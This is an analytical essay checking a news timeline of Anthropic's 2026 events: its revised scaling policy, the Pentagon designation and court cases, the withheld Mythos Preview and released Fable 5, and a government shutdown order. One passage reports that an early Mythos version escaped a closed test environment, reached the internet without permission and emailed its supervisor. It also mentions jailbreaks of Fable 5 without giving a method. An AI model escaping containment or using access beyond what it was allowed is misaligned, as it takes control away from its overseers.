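The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* presents these events as a paradox. In its timeline, the company that warned most about AI weakened its safety pledge, withheld a model as too dangerous, released a version of it anyway and prepared to sell shares. The government it had asked to act then shut down Anthropic's models. Anthropic's documents support most of the timeline, but several details are wrong or missing, and they affect how hypocritical the company looks.

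### The January essay and the February pledge

In January Amodei published a 19,000-word essay about what he calls powerful AI. As Amodei defines it in *The Adolescence of Technology*, this would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to do whatever a person can do at a computer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he expected such systems within a year or two, and that he warned of mass job losses and of machines that could produce biological agents or weapons. (The Next Web dates the essay to 27 January, but Axios covered it the day before.)

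A month later Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules it had set for its own models in 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the rules as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy required certain protections once a model reached a set threshold, such as being able to significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. If Anthropic didn't have those protections in place, it had to find an equally good stopgap, withdraw the model or pause the training of stronger ones.

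Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | No dangerous model without adequate safeguards | A list of measures Anthropic will take whatever others do, plus recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone |
| When Anthropic must delay a model | Whenever the required safeguards are not ready | For its most capable future models, if it has a clear lead or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards |
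| Hacking ability | Under assessment, with no required safeguards | Not on the list of thresholds |
| Reports to the public | Summaries of tests and safeguards when it releases a model | The same kind of information in broader Risk Reports every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, a single company could not provide some of the protections that stronger models would need. The research institute RAND had judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

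Anthropic argues in its new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as telling Time magazine that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic had never bound itself as tightly as many people thought. A footnote in the old policy let it lower its requirements if a rival was about to pass a threshold without similar protections, but it would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, admits in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that the company was responsible for the impression that it would pause alone. He had pushed for the change for about a year and saw it mainly as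 a way to fix design flaws.

Outsiders were less enthusiastic. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research group GovAI, were rather negative at first but became more positive. They liked the Risk Reports and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place. But they thought dropping the promise to pause made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worried about "frog-boiling", in which a company without firm limits talks itself into one small concession after another.

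Anthropic must still take some safety measures regardless of what its competitors do, and where competitors have strong safeguards it promises to "meet or exceed" them. The Next Web's summary, that Anthropic now promises only to match its competitors' safety efforts, is therefore too harsh, but the timeline is right that the central promise had gone.

The policy change is less relevant to the June block than its timing suggests. Neither version required safeguards against Fable 5's hacking ability, so neither would have kept the model off the market because of it. The old policy required a procedure for severe jailbreaks, including restricting access in an emergency, and the governance section of version 3.0 does not repeat that requirement. But Anthropic considered Amazon's jailbreak minor, so it would presumably have kept Fable 5 online under the old policy too. By June the company was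 on version 3.3, according to its list of revisions, and had clarified in April that it remained free to pause.

### The Pentagon's designation

On the day the new policy took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei an ultimatum. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the later court opinion, reports that Anthropic had until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused on 26 February, keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

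A direct link between the ultimatum and the weaker pledge is unlikely, though Engadget presented them as parts of one chilling story. Karnofsky had been working on the policy for a year, it did not cover the uses the Pentagon wanted, and Anthropic turned Hegseth down two days after publishing it.

The Pentagon dispute also complicates the idea that Anthropic simply wanted more government control. Officials punished the company in March for restricting its model too much, and in June for restricting another too little. Trust was a problem in both cases. In May the government's lawyer told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that did not trust the model could stop buying it.

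*Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, nine days before the export controls. Hegseth celebrated the controls, writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon was right to have thrown Anthropic out (quoted in Rozenshtein). This shows that he felt vindicated, but not that he had any part in Lutnick's decision.

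Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the results conflict. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March, rejecting what she called an "Orwellian notion", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the California court ruled against the Pentagon again in August. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the court found the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, holding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view of the risk. The dissenter was Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in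 May, according to AP (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take it.

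### Withholding one model and releasing another

Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos Preview was its most effective warning, because the company acted on it by keeping the model from the public. The Next Web reports that during testing, an early version escaped from a closed test environment, got onto the internet without permission and emailed the researcher supervising it to report its success.

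The Next Web says that Anthropic later "released that model anyway". The public never got Mythos Preview, but the model behind Fable 5 was slightly better at hacking, so Anthropic's defence depends on Fable's classifiers. A week before the launch, the company had said it knew of no developer with safeguards good enough for a general release. AISI's jailbreak gives some reason to doubt that Anthropic had such safeguards by 9 June.

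The timeline is inconsistent about when Anthropic filed for its share sale. It lists the confidential filing on 1 June and the release of Fable 5 on 9 June, eight days later, but also places the release four days before the filing. That would put the filing on 13 June, the day after the shutdown, which is hard to believe.

A launch just before a filing looks like an attempt to impress investors. Correcting the date weakens that suspicion only slightly, because a company that has filed but not yet sold its shares has just as much reason to want a successful launch.

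On 5 June, after the filing and four days before it launched the most capable public model in the world, Anthropic called for the leading AI companies to slow down together. It warned that AI systems might soon build better versions of themselves faster than society could cope, but did not offer to stop alone. The call probably came in *When AI Builds Itself*, an Anthropic Institute paper on the same subject that Amodei cites in his June essay.

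Anthropic's position is not strictly contradictory, because it had said since February that a pause by one company would achieve little, and that argument leads to a coordinated slowdown. The argument is also convenient, because a company can use it to justify almost any release as long as its competitors don't pause. The best evidence that Anthropic doesn't use it that way is that it held back Mythos Preview when nobody else had agreed to hold back anything.

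### Whether the warnings provoked the order

Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed the June order on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". "One reaps what one sows," he wrote, according to Just Security. Adam Thierer, who opposed the order as an escalation, also thought Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington".

Anthropic's warnings affected how officials saw its models. Bessent worried about Mythos and the banks in the spring, soon after Anthropic announced that the model was too dangerous to release. Amodei's comparison of AI to a nuclear bomb also made his response on 12 June harder for officials to understand. If he had spent the year describing Mythos as a useful tool for programmers, Jassy's call might well have worried them less.

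But officials had evidence besides Amodei's warnings. British government testers had measured what Mythos Preview could do, and Amazon, not Anthropic, raised the alarm about Fable 5. Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 because it had similar abilities, though OpenAI had not called the model too dangerous for the public. The 10 June essay can hardly have caused the order, since the telecoms dispute had already led officials to consider export controls.

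In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to get the regulation it wanted. After the June order he said, as quoted by Rozenshtein, that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". The two charges are hard to reconcile, because officials had little reason to take Fable 5 offline if Anthropic was exaggerating the danger. If the danger was real, the earlier warnings were fair, and the better criticism is that Anthropic did not act on them when its own product was at stake.

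That criticism has some merit. The public evidence mostly supports Amodei's view that the jailbreak was minor, but he was judging his own product days after a launch and a share filing. His essay argues that AI companies should not make the final decision in that situation.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics suspect Anthropic of describing frightening futures to capture its regulators and win strict rules that would lock in its lead rather than serve the public, or just to advertise how powerful its models are. On 10 June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the new essay would revive both accusations and noted that Anthropic's proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

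Anthropic's proposals count against the simplest version of the charge, that it wants to overload start-ups with paperwork. The legislation it wants, summarised in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would cover only models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, and only if the developer had more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on global revenue, so Anthropic and its largest rivals would face the biggest ones.

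A more plausible version of the argument is that complying might cost Anthropic less than it would cost a large competitor that publishes little, because Anthropic already publishes much of what the law would require, including risk reports. A well-funded newcomer would come under the rules as soon as it spent enough to compete. But California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks and test results, as Anthropic points out, so part of this advantage would exist without the new law.

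The warnings do not seem to have hurt Anthropic's business. Engadget put the company's value at $380 billion in February, and by late June it was more than $900 billion. Fast-growing sales probably explain most of the rise, but a reputation for building an exceptionally dangerous hacking tool may have helped the company sell to banks and security firms. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei denies that public fear of AI is a matter of marketing, and writes that people worry because "they correctly perceive that its risks are real".

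The events of June fit poorly with the theory that Anthropic was capturing the government, because Anthropic was the only developer the government restricted by order. Anthropic may have had no such strategy, or it may have had one that failed, so the outcome is weak evidence of its motive. The terms of the proposed law are better evidence, and they look more like rules for Anthropic and its main competitors than a barrier against small ones.

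### What Amodei asked for and what he got

The writer SE Gyges concluded more simply that Anthropic got the power it had asked for. Amodei's wording supports this reading more than his defenders usually admit. He compares AI models to aircraft and wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies planes in the United States. If a model fails to meet high safety standards, he writes, its release should be "blocked or reversed". So he was asking for a power to recall models already on the market as well as to stop new ones, and Lutnick recalled two models that week.

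The rest of the essay describes something quite different from the order.

| | What Amodei proposed on 10 June | What happened on 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A new law | Existing export control rules |
| Evidence | Mandatory tests by a qualified third party | Amazon's report, which the NSA had less than a day to check |
| Risks covered | Hacking, biological weapons, loss of control of AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three | Hacking, and the chance that foreign military intelligence would get the models |
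| Developers covered | All those above a threshold of computing power | Anthropic |
| Limits on officials | "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" | No published criteria, deadline or appeal |

Amodei would have let either a government agency or private organisations inspected by the government do the testing. Because Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it, it was not the kind of independent tester he had in mind.

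The order also conflicted with Amodei's views on foreign policy. He wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips, the benefits of AI and the work of defending against AI attacks. But Lutnick's letter applied the same licence requirement to a British bank as to a Chinese one.

Rozenshtein concluded that a "standardless export letter" was presumably not what Amodei had in mind. That is fair, and Amodei had published the essay's conditions two days before the shutdown, so Anthropic did not invent them afterwards as a defence. But the conditions were rather vague. Neither the essay nor Anthropic's summary of its framework explains what would prevent favouritism, for example whether a company could appeal to a court or how quickly officials would have to give reasons.

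The aircraft comparison also allows for emergencies. The FAA can ground a type of plane immediately when it learns of a serious danger, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. A similar AI regulator might have suspended Fable 5 on a Friday afternoon too, before any third party had finished testing the jailbreak. But it would have needed stronger evidence than the public has seen, and Anthropic would have known in advance what kind of evidence could justify a suspension.

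AISI was still developing its jailbreak when Anthropic released Fable 5. The mandatory outside review that Anthropic proposed might have delayed the launch until AISI had a result. Officials would then have argued about the test results before anyone depended on the model, which would have been better for customers and probably for Anthropic.

SE Gyges's reading is better as a warning about the politics than as a description of the essay. Amodei asked for both a power and limits on it, but the government could use the power without waiting for Congress to write the limits. He saw at least part of this danger, writing that AI may soon be something that "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies".
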